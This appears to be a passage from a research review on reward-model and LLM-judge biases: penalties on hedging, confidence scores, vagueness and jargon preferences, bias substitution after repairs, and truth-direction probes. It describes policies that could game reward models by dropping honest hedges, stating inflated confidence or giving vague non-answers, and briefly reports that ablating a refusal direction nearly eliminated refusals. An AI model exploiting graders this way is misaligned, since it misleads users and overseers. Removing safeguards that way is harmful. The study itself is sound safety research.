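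The direction may still contain more than hedging. In one Skywork model, the repair shrank the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2 but barely changed accuracy. Most of that gap evidently lay along the removed direction, even though few of the benchmark's responses are likely to differ mainly in hedging. Fein and colleagues interpret such shrinkage as the removal of misleading surface cues. It could also mean that the direction overlaps with general quality, and that other directions carry enough of the same information to preserve the ranking.

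In RLHF, the optimal policy depends on the gap divided by β, so cutting the gap to a quarter of its size has the same effect as making β four times as large. If a developer switched to the repaired reward model without lowering β, training would push the policy toward good answers much more weakly.

### The check on RewardBench 2

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the repair, according to the paper's summary, though the figures for individual models average a trivially different 69.8% after it. DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, which is about chance level, and none of the others moved by more than 0.6 points. The formal test only rules out an average loss of more than 5 points, roughly the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard, but the measured changes were all smaller than that.

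Accuracy would also stay unchanged if the repair had no effect on ordinary text. To check this, the researchers collected the 257 cases in which the repair changed which response a reward model preferred. They had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10, without telling it which model preferred which response. The responses preferred after the repair averaged 3.29, and those preferred before it averaged 2.40. The probe therefore responds to more than its one sentence, though the difference of 0.89 is modest.

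These results come from scoring finished text. The study did not test whether a policy trained with a repaired reward model hedged more often when it was wrong, which is what a developer would want to know.

### Confidence as a number

Some policies state their confidence as a score, which is easier to analyse than a phrase. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added random confidence scores to the responses in the original RewardBench, along with a prompt explaining the scale. Scores of 7 to 10 counted as high confidence and 0 to 3 as low. When two copies of a response differed only in the confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether RewardBench had labelled the response chosen or rejected. When the rejected response had the high score and the chosen response had the low one, the models preferred the rejected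 response much more often than without scores.

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs, both during training. One fine-tunes the reward model on additional comparisons, in which the chosen response should score higher with high confidence than with low, and the rejected response the reverse. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It strips the stated confidence s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, from the response, obtains the reward r for the text alone, and compares r with a running average m of recent rewards:

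```
adjusted reward = r + 2 (r - m)(s - 0.5)
```

Suppose the average reward is 1. With full confidence, an answer with a reward of 3 gets 5, and an answer with a reward of -1 gets -3. With zero confidence, both get the average of 1. Full confidence therefore doubles the distance between an answer's reward and the average, whether the reward is above or below it.

Because the adjustment is linear in s, a policy that maximised it would state full confidence whenever the expected reward was above average and zero confidence otherwise, with no reason to state 60% or 70%. A quadratic penalty on the difference between stated confidence and the outcome would favour such intermediate values when they are accurate. The rule also measures success by the reward model's score rather than the facts, so a policy could learn to be confident in falsehoods that the reward model scores highly.

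In practice, training stopped well short of those extremes. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a Llama 3 8B model with ordinary training had a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 0.173. The fine-tuned reward model lowered this to 0.121, and the adjusted reward lowered it to 0.046. Accuracy stayed near 77%. But stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as poorly under all three methods, with an AUC of 0.58 for ordinary training, 0.56 for the fine-tuned reward model and 0.58 for the adjusted reward. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from lower confidence overall, not from better detection of wrong answers.

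The evidence that RLHF itself harmed calibration is mixed. According to the paper, ordinary training made calibration worse than in the starting models. But in the paper's Llama 3 results, ordinary training reduced calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons. This is probably because accuracy usually rose, which brought it closer to the models' confidence, which was already too high.

Fein and colleagues ran a related test on their five reward models. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They then correlated that level with whether the model had picked the right answer on its own. A model that always gave the top score to "high" would show no correlation.

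| Reward model | No removal | Half removal (α = 0.5) | Full removal (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Fully removing the confidence direction more than doubled the correlation in both Qwen-based models but cut it by more than half in both Llama-based ones. The Llama-based models had the highest correlations before removal, so their confidence directions probably contained real information about correctness as well as bias. A removal strength that works for one reward model can therefore damage another, and developers need a set of questions with known answers to choose it.

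### LLM judges that have the answer

A judge with a reference answer does not need to infer accuracy from tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether LLM judges still do. In its question-answering part, a judge sees a factual question, the reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct. The 2,000 responses came from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. GPT-4o rewrote each one twice, once with a hedge and once with an emphatic expression, and human annotators checked the rewrites.

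On correct GPT-4 responses, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B as a judge fell from 95.0% to 47.8% when the response contained a hedge, and to 90.1% when it contained an emphatic expression. On incorrect responses, a hedge raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 87.2%. The judge marked far more responses as wrong when they were hedged, whether or not they were correct, so its gain on incorrect responses didn't come from spotting errors better. The accuracy of the much larger Llama-3-70B on the correct responses barely changed, from 94.8% to 91.8%.

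A strict judge could mistake some of the hedged responses for refusals. One response in the benchmark, for example, begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then answers the question. Even so, Llama-3-8B should not have rejected half of the correct responses, because it had the reference answers.

The three styles ranked in the same order as in DeBERTa's rewards, with plain wording first, emphatic wording second and hedged wording last, even though the two kinds of grader are quite different. The same order held for most judges in a second part of the benchmark, where they chose between a correct and an incorrect response. In an additional experiment, adding hedges to a stronger model's responses switched over 30% of the judges' preferences to a weaker model's responses. All five judges tested were sensitive to such wording, though the larger ones were less so.

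Human judges in the same study decided by correctness and ignored the hedges. This is compatible with the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, because a person can dislike a hedge and still mark the answer as right. The EMBER annotators had to say whether a response was correct, whereas annotators of preference pairs say which response they like better.

### The case for penalising low confidence

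*Beyond Correctness* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Correctness and Confidence Reward Model (C2RM), which deliberately gives some correct answers lower scores because the language model that produced them was unsure.

Reinforcement learning on science and mathematics questions can reward lucky guesses, because a program often checks only the final answer. A small language model that doesn't know the subject may reason badly, choose the right option by chance, and still earn full reward, which reinforces the bad reasoning.

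To find such guesses, He and colleagues had language models answer each question repeatedly. They counted an answer as certain if it appeared in at least half of the samples, and as uncertain otherwise. Tone doesn't affect this label, so a response that says "the answer is definitely C" is uncertain if the model usually gives a different answer, and even a heavily hedged response is certain if the model usually gives the same answer.

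This gives four types of response. The researchers chose only responses that were both correct and certain as the preferred half of a pair. The rejected half could be correct but uncertain, wrong but certain, or wrong and uncertain. Both answers were correct in roughly a quarter of the pairs. The researchers trained the reward model, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 20,000 examples.

The design conflicts with Fein and colleagues' ranking less than it first appears to. Both place a confident correct answer at the top. No C2RM pair compares an uncertain correct answer with a confident wrong one, so the training data don't rank either above the other.

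The results depend on how one uses the reward model. The table compares C2RM with versions trained only on correctness or only on certainty. The first column gives the average accuracy on three tests when each model picks the best of five responses. The last column gives a policy's average accuracy on four tests after reinforcement learning with each model.

| Reward signal | Best of five | JudgeBench | Policy after training |
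|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 47.53% | 62.00% | 47.52% |
| Correctness only | 47.43% | 63.14% | 48.60% |
| Certainty only | 48.35% | 60.29% | 47.81% |
| C2RM | 47.55% | 64.28% | 53.10% |
| Program that checks the final answer | – | – | 49.94% |

In best-of-five selection, C2RM beat the older Skywork model by 0.02 points, and the version that ignored correctness did better than both. The case for C2RM depends on the last column, where the policy trained with it beat the one trained with the checking program by 3.2 points.

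That lead varies across tests. C2RM's policy was 5.4 points ahead on a logic test and 1.7 ahead on MMLU-Pro, but 1.0 behind on mathematics, where the policy trained on correctness alone scored highest. The GPQA scores are consistent with a set of 198 questions, so its 6.6-point lead there amounts to 13 questions. He et al. attribute the overall gain to the penalty on lucky guesses, and also suggest that the penalty helps by spreading the rewards out more. The comparison with the correctness-only version supports crediting the penalty, but it doesn't show whether the penalty helps by discouraging lucky guesses or by spreading out the rewards.

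The method could penalise honest hedges. Although the labels come from repeated sampling, the trained reward model receives only one response and has to predict from its text whether the language model would give the same answer again. He et al. suspect that the certainty-only version did this partly by detecting wording associated with uncertainty. If C2RM does too, a policy could avoid the penalty by dropping the hedge without learning anything. They didn't test whether this happens.

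### Choosing between the two policies

Penalizing uncertain correct answers makes sense when training a policy to solve problems. No reader relies on the answers it gives during training, the developer has the answer key, and the purpose is to strengthen reasoning that works reliably, so a correct guess is worth little. The same penalty would be harmful in a grader that shapes how an assistant talks to users, because it would remove the expressions of uncertainty that help users decide when to check an answer.

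Users depend heavily on that signal. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with the opening of an AI system's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on about 90% of the emphatic openings and almost as many of the plain ones, but on only about 10% of the hedged ones. A plain wrong answer like B therefore misleads people nearly as much as one that claims certainty, which supports ranking B last.

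Participants also played 50 rounds of a game in which they earned a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When the system hedged only its wrong answers, they decided correctly 97% of the time. For other groups, the system's tone was misleading five times in the first 20 rounds. Participants who saw it hedge correct answers made good decisions 66% of the time at first and 98% in the remaining rounds. Those who saw it give wrong answers confidently managed 76% at first and only 86% later, even though its tone was by then reliable. Each group had only 25 people, and the questions were all about obscure capitals. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, users recover faster from too much hedging than from false confidence.

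The two approaches could also be combined. Fein and colleagues' ranking rewards hedges according to whether the answer is right, but a grader that sees one response can't tell whether the policy was sure of its answer. Repeated sampling gives an estimate of that. A developer could sample the sky question several times and penalise the hedge in D only if the policy gives the scattering explanation nearly every time. The grader would still need to check accuracy, because a policy could consistently give a wrong answer, such as "the sky reflects the ocean".

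## A vague answer against a specific explanation

A policy that loses reward both for hedging and for being wrong can avoid both penalties by saying nothing specific. Answer C in the sky example does this by attributing the sky's colour to "well-understood properties of light and air". *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest among published tests to comparing C with A, the scattering explanation. It paired vague answers with specific ones and found that reward models disagreed with human readers more than half the time. It ran the same test on jargon, length, list formatting and sycophancy.

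### Rewriting an answer twice

GPT-4o first wrote an ordinary answer to each question, then rewrote it to be more general, mentioning many aspects of the topic without explaining any in detail. Language models also tend to change phrasing and tone when they rewrite a text, so a reward model comparing this vague version with the original might respond to those changes rather than to the vagueness. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the vague version once more, choosing the most relevant aspect and explaining it in depth at about the same length. The test compares the two rewritten versions, so both contain changes from rewriting.

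The vague answers are longer than C and cover more, but like C, they name a subject without explaining it. The vague answer in each pair also touches on many aspects, while the specific one concentrates on one, so a reader who wanted an overview could reasonably prefer the vague answer.

The vagueness test used 100 questions about research on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. People wrote 78 of them for an earlier dataset, and the researchers generated the other 22. They chose scientific questions because these call for detail, so preferring vague answers would be a clear flaw.

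Three people voted on each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers voted on the other four features, but the vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so the paper's own authors voted on those. The authors could judge the content better than crowdworkers, but they knew the hypothesis and could probably recognise which answer was meant to be vague.

Ninety-eight vagueness pairs remained after ties and three-way splits were dropped. The published agreement rate of 85.7% counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so 56 pairs were unanimous and 42 were split. Three people choosing between the answers by coin toss would average 75% on this measure. The crowdworkers scored only 77.3% on jargon and 71.9% on length. Different voters could have reversed many of those majorities, so even an excellent reward model would often disagree with them.

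### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a grader prefers the answer with more of a given feature, here vagueness. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the grader's choice differs from the human majority's. This is different from the calibration error in the previous section, which compared stated confidence with accuracy.

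The following table shows both with invented rewards for five pairs.

| Question | Reward, specific | Reward, vague | Reward model prefers | People prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | 1.2 | 1.6 | Vague | Specific |
| Why do leaves turn red? | 0.9 | 1.4 | Vague | Specific |
| Why does ice float? | 2.0 | 1.1 | Specific | Specific |
| Why is the sea salty? | 0.7 | 0.8 | Vague | Vague |
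| Why do people yawn? | 1.5 | 0.6 | Specific | Vague |

The reward model scores the vague answer higher in three of the five pairs, and people prefer it in two, so the skews are 60% and 40%. The model and people disagree on the sky, the leaves and yawning, which makes the miscalibration 60%. The skews differ by only 20 points because the disagreement over yawning runs in the opposite direction and cancels one of the other two. A grader can therefore choose vague answers as often as people do and still disagree with them on most questions.

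### How reward models and LLM judges chose

The researchers tested four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the earlier Skywork dataset. On average, the models preferred the vague answer in about 61% of pairs. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for both vagueness and jargon, and averaged 39.4% over the five features. Because the four models were trained on the same data, they may share its flaws, and the results may not apply to reward models trained on other data.

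The jargon pairs came from ordinary chatbot questions. In one of the paper's illustrations, exercise that "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes exercise that "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The reward models preferred the technical version 47.5% of the time, so they had no overall taste for jargon. The crowdworkers preferred it only 20.9% of the time. A grader that ignored the text and picked the technical version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with them on

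```
0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 48.5%
```

of the pairs, slightly less than the reward models did. A rule that always picked the plainer answer would have disagreed on only 20.9%. The reward models' choices on jargon thus carried almost no information about what these readers wanted, though specialists might have voted differently.

One of the vagueness questions is about how researchers have studied clarification questions, which a computer asks when a request is ambiguous. The specific answer describes the shift to language models such as BERT and GPT, training on dialogues that contain ambiguity, and work on recognising what kind of clarification a user needs. The vague answer calls the subject multifaceted and offers a general phrase about each of data, technology, evaluation, applications and future directions. Most of the human evaluators chose the specific answer, but the reward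 model scored the vague one higher.

This pair also shows how hard it is to change one feature alone. An instruction to touch briefly on many aspects tends to produce a list, and the vague answer is a series of labelled points, while the specific one is continuous prose. In the separate test of formatting, the reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists.

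The researchers also tested three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The judges favoured vague answers more than people did, and they disagreed most with the human majority on vagueness and length. They chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. LLM judges have sometimes credited responses with almost no content. The researchers' prompt asked only which response was better and didn't mention accuracy or detail, so a prompt that asked for a specific explanation might have led to better choices.

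None of these figures measures truth. The voters said which answer they preferred, and nobody systematically checked the facts in either version. GPT-4o had to add detail to the specific answers without consulting sources, so some of that detail may be false. Where it is false, preferring the vague answer could be correct.

### Why vague answers might win

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so annotators mark them down less often. The ocean answer contains a claim that an annotator can look up and reject. The only claim to look up in C is that light and air have well-understood properties, which is true.

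This could teach a reward model to favour vagueness even if annotators prefer correct explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vague answer beats a correct specific one 30% of the time and a false specific one 80% of the time. If 40% of the specific answers are false, the vague answers win

```
0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 50%
```

of all comparisons. With a larger share of false answers, the vague ones win more often than they lose. A reward model that couldn't tell the true explanations from the false ones would then do best by preferring the vague answer every time. On this account, the taste for vagueness comes partly from ignorance, and a reward model that knew more physics would have less use for it.

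The paper's analysis of the training data gives this explanation only limited support. In 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, annotators chose the answer formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when the other was not, and the answer containing jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A reward model could have learned to prefer lists or jargon from such labels. But vagueness correlated with the annotators' choices about as it did in the rewritten pairs, where people leaned towards the specific answer, so the data contain no clear sign that annotators favoured vague answers overall.

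On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and -0.12 with human choices, where a positive value means that the answer with more of the feature tends to be chosen. The reward model therefore favored features that people, on average, slightly disliked. But these averages combine lists, which people mostly liked, with jargon, which they mostly didn't, and they don't show where the reward model's preferences came from. To test the proposed cause, researchers would have to sort the specific answers in the training data into true and false ones and check whether vague answers are preferred mainly over the false ones.

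### Adding pairs in which the vague answer loses

To repair the reward models, the researchers took Skywork pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to be vague, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then trained the models further on 1,000 of these pairs. They did the same for the other features, using 500 to 1,000 examples each, and mixed in some ordinary pairs for jargon and list formatting.

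In training, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answers, so a reward model could in principle do well by penalising its rewrites. That shortcut would help little in the test, where both answers are rewrites, which makes the results more credible.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

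| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | -29.8 (-43.2 to -16.5) | -22.7 (-36.0 to -9.4) |
| Jargon | -25.8 (-39.1 to -12.5) | -17.0 (-31.1 to -2.9) |
| Length | -15.2 (-29.7 to -0.7) | -3.4 (-17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | -10.0 (-20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (-5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | -7.9 (-22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (-11.0 to 18.7) |

The whole improvement in average miscalibration came from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration on the other three features rose by an average of 1.7 points, well within the margin of error. Before training, the reward models already matched people on lists and favored agreeable answers less than people did, so training against those features moved them further from the human votes. Even on vagueness, the trained models disagreed with the human majority on more than a quarter of the pairs.

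Scores on the original RewardBench stayed almost the same. Repairing length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, also reduced the skew toward vague answers, from about 61% to 38.5%, and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

The training and test pairs used the same instruction for making an answer vague, so the repaired models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's particular version of vagueness. The vague answer was also never the better one in the added pairs, so they included examples of A beating C but none of C beating the ocean answer, B. A reward model trained on them could learn to penalise vagueness even when the alternative is specific but false.

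Some of the improvement might also have come from the extra training, since the researchers compared the repaired models only with the originals. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on three other reward models in *RewardExplainer*. They trained a language model to describe what a reward model seems to favour, and checked each description by adding the feature to one answer and removing it from another. For one of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six suspect features. Two of these, broadening an answer beyond the question and using polished, technical wording, resemble vagueness and jargon.

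They then added suspect features to rejected answers, as in the earlier repair, and trained each reward model on the new pairs. They trained a second copy of each model on the same number of ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model wrongly rewards answers that exploit such weaknesses.

| Reward model | Original | With ordinary pairs | With targeted pairs |
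|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary pairs alone produced about 60% to 70% of the gain. The targeted pairs added 2.5 to 3 points in the two older models but only 0.4 in the newest, which had less to correct. On a second bias benchmark, the targeted pairs had an advantage of 4.4 and 5.3 points in the older models and again almost none in the newest.

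Another of the six features was "credibility through quantified uncertainty". Its example adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" to an answer, though nothing in the question supports that figure. Invented precision should lower an answer's score, but a reward model trained to reject such answers might also learn to penalise accurate statements of uncertainty. That would worsen the bias against hedging described in the previous section.

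### When a repair moves the problem elsewhere

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of side effect. When a developer stops a reward model from rewarding one feature, training still pushes the policy toward higher reward, and the policy may shift to another feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this bias substitution.

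The invented rewards from the first section show how it could happen with vagueness. A scored 2.20, and B and C both scored 0.90. Suppose a repair subtracts 0.5 from vague answers. A's lead over C grows from 1.30 to 1.80, so a test on pairs like A and C would show an improvement. But a policy that has never learned about scattering can't write A. If B and C were equally likely before training, then without the repair, the ideal policy under RLHF would keep them equally likely. With β = 0.1, the repair makes B 148 times as likely as C. The test wouldn't detect that the repair had replaced a non-answer with a falsehood.

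Lamparth and colleagues showed a similar effect in a real training run by suppressing response length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored well in the factual accuracy tests in earlier sections. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response and ran each version four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
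|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open trivia questions) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error on TriviaQA | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended. At the highest penalty setting, however, the policy answered fewer trivia questions correctly and stated more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became worse at predicting which answers were right, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to those of the untrained model, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the change. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems.

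The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedges because they take up words, and that reward models already favour confident wording. This would account for the 4-point rise in confidence, but it doesn't necessarily explain the 15-point fall in accuracy, because removing a hedge doesn't by itself make an answer false. The experiment doesn't establish why accuracy fell, and the researchers didn't directly test whether the policy was relying more on confident wording to earn reward. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment used only one policy and one reward model.

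The paper also proves more generally that a repair's score on a test of fixed answer pairs doesn't determine its effect in training. With the same score, the same repair can make the policy's answers better or worse, and in either case it may or may not strengthen another bias. The proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the test the same and varies only the policy that training starts from. Adding more features to the test doesn't help, and neither does knowing the true quality of every answer in it.

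Length bias can be hard to remove in practice. One published method reduced the strength of the correlation between reward and length across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-N compares, the correlation grew slightly stronger, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such repairs and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend using a repaired reward model for best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two starting policies, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses. Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor He and colleagues trained a policy with their repaired models. For vagueness, the most informative check would be to give the policy questions it can't answer and count how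 many of its vague answers become correct explanations, how many become admissions of ignorance and how many become specific falsehoods.

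## Reward models trained on true and false statements

Most of the reward models in the earlier sections learned from preference pairs, which reflect tone, length and many other qualities besides accuracy. A developer could avoid this by training on pairs of one true and one false statement. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models this way and found, unexpectedly, that the models tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones.

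The researchers wanted to explain an earlier finding that language models often shift to the political left during fine-tuning. They isolated truthfulness, which preference datasets usually combine with helpfulness and harmlessness, to see whether it contributed to the shift.

### Four sets of facts and a political test

The training pairs came from four datasets.

| Dataset | Subject | True example | False example |
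|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models into falsehoods | Saying "Bloody Mary" to a mirror shows you your reflection | It summons Bloody Mary |
| FEVER | People and things with Wikipedia entries | Usain Bolt sprints | Usain Bolt can't compete in sports |
| SciQ | Science | The ozone layer protects the earth from UV radiation | It protects the earth from pollution |
| Generated facts | 4,000 simple statements by GPT-4 and Gemini | Orangutans are great apes | The first human walked on the moon in the 1950s |

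In the first three, both statements respond to the same prompt. The researchers paired the generated statements at random, so a true statement about apes could be matched with a false one about the moon. They inspected several hundred of these statements and judged 90% to 95% to be objectively true or false.

The researchers started from Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of language models whose training text is public, and none of these models had previously been trained on preferences. Three sizes and four datasets gave 12 combinations, and the researchers trained each one five times, using a different 80% of the data each time.

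The paper doesn't report how often the models scored the true statement higher on the 20% they hadn't seen. This is a serious gap, because if a reward model had barely learned to tell true statements from false ones, its scores on anything else would be poor evidence about truth.

To keep politics out of the training data, the researchers searched for political keywords, read the matches and removed the political ones. These made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset. One of the few examples with a possible leaning was a question about the main cause of recent global warming, with "human actions" as the correct answer. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to screen 1,000 examples from each dataset, and again found very little political content.

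The political test, TwinViews-13k, has 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that paid family leave should be mandatory, and the right-leaning one is that it should be left to employers. Many of the statements are opinions about policy, so a reward model that scored only factual accuracy would have little basis for favouring either side.

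The left-leaning statements still received the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size. Part of that growth may come from the training method, because the researchers retrained every weight of the smallest model but trained only a small set of added weights in the two larger ones. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary preference data also leaned left. The larger ones leaned further, but their training data also differed.

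The next table gives the average reward for left-leaning statements minus the average for right-leaning ones on each of five topics, computed from the paper's regression results. The two columns use different reward scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
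| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | -0.15 |
| Taxation | -0.13 | -0.03 |

### Why did they lean left?

Leftover political content is an unlikely cause, since there was little to begin with and the researchers removed what they found. A search for explicitly political content could still miss facts that readers associate with one side, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that which facts are politicised varies over time and between countries.

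Wording is a more plausible cause. In the paper's samples, FEVER's false statements often use negative wording, such as "refused", "incapable" or "only ever". Several of the right-leaning samples also oppose or restrict something. A reward model that learned to mark down negative wording might therefore mark down right-leaning statements too.

The researchers tested this with a simple classifier that used only sequences of up to three words. After training on the generated facts, it showed a political lean similar to that of the reward models, so wording may well explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to theirs. But such a classifier can't detect a generally negative tone, so a subtler effect of wording remains possible. The political statements could also contribute. According to the paper, the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to match each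 pair in style and length, but the prompt in the appendix doesn't include this instruction.

The reward models may also have learned to associate truth with left-leaning politics. If accurate writing in Pythia's large body of training text tends to share vocabulary or attitudes with left-leaning writing, training on facts could strengthen that association. A larger model would have picked up more such associations, which would fit the increase in political bias with model size.

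The results by topic fit poorly with a simpler version of this explanation, that left-leaning statements contain more established facts. If that were the reason, the gap should be large on climate change, where political statements can directly contradict scientific findings. But in the models trained on facts, the gap was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, and disputes about unions depend heavily on values. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher.

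The cause is therefore still unknown, and the result may be specific to its time, since it comes from small models and from political statements that GPT-3.5 wrote from a largely American perspective. But it illustrates a general difficulty with truth labels. Many rules can separate a set of true statements from a set of false ones, and a reward model may learn a rule that has little to do with truth. Whether it can learn a better one depends partly on what the underlying language model already represents.

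### A direction for truth

Language models appear to represent the difference between simple true and false statements. Researchers find this representation, called a truth direction, using the method described earlier for hedging, but with true and false statements instead of hedged and direct ones. A probe can then classify a new statement by how far the model's activations for it extend along that direction.

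Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether the direction survives the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They computed it from five datasets of simple statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, then used it as a probe on a sixth. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, probes computed from the assistant's own activations classified 82% to 99% of statements correctly, depending on the dataset. Probes computed from the base model were slightly more accurate on the same activations in some cases and slightly less in others, by at most 3.8 percentage points.

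The researchers also tested whether the truth direction affects what the model writes. They asked the assistant to label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE", and added or subtracted the direction while it processed the statements. The base model's direction produced 66% to 90% of the largest possible change in the relative probability of the two labels, and the assistant's own direction produced 62% to 88%. So after post-training, the direction could still be read from the model and still affected its answers.

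Post-training does change some directions. Removing the assistant's own direction for refusing harmful requests cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, whereas removing the base model's refusal direction left them at 95%. The method can evidently detect such changes.

Du and colleagues didn't test reward models. Developers usually build reward models from language models like the ones in the experiment, so a reward model probably starts out with a similar truth direction. Preference training might weaken it, though.

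The statements in these tests were also very simple. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) made them progressively harder in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. The easiest statements name a city and its country. Harder ones require counting, for example "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities. The arithmetic statements contain one, two or three operations.

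In Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly when the model only had to recall one or two facts. A probe trained on counts over five cities reached an AUC of 0.82 on that task, where 0.5 is guessing, but a probe trained on counts over two cities reached only 0.57 on it. The model had some information about whether the five-city counts were right, but along a different direction from the one the two-city probe learned. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic also did poorly on three operations, with an AUC below 0.65.

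Even for recall, the direction a probe finds depends on the layer. An early-layer probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified nearly all negated statements, so it had apparently learned something about the form of the sentence. Probes from the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

The direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Du and colleagues also asked for a verdict on each statement. A reward model scores responses without such a question in the prompt, so a direction found by questioning an assistant may not be the one that affects the score.

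These results suggest that a reward model could recognise "the sky reflects the ocean" as false, since that takes little more than recall, but would have more trouble detecting a faulty step in the middle of a long explanation. However, counting and arithmetic are imperfect substitutes for explanations, and the harder statements were also longer. The experiments covered models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may do better. The experiments also looked only at the last token, and the information may exist in a form that a single direction can't capture.

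### Having the information and using it

A reward model can represent the truth of an answer and give it almost no weight. Suppose its final activations include one number for truth, 1 for a true answer and -1 for a false one, and another for polish. The last layer computes

```
reward = 0.1 × truth + 1.0 × polish
```

A true but plain answer about scattering, with a polish of 0.2, gets a reward of 0.3, while a false but polished answer about the ocean, with a polish of 0.8, gets 0.7. A probe that reads the truth number would classify both answers correctly, even though the false one gets the higher reward. Probes can therefore show what information is available, but showing whether the reward depends on it requires a different test.

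In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built MRMBench, a set of probing tests for reward models. They keep the reward model fixed and train a small classifier on its activations at the end of each response to predict ratings for six qualities, including correctness. The correctness test uses 1,038 responses from HelpSteer, Nvidia's first set of annotator ratings. Its Easy version has two labels, correct and incorrect, and its Hard version adds "partially correct".

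| Model | Correctness, Easy | Correctness, Hard |
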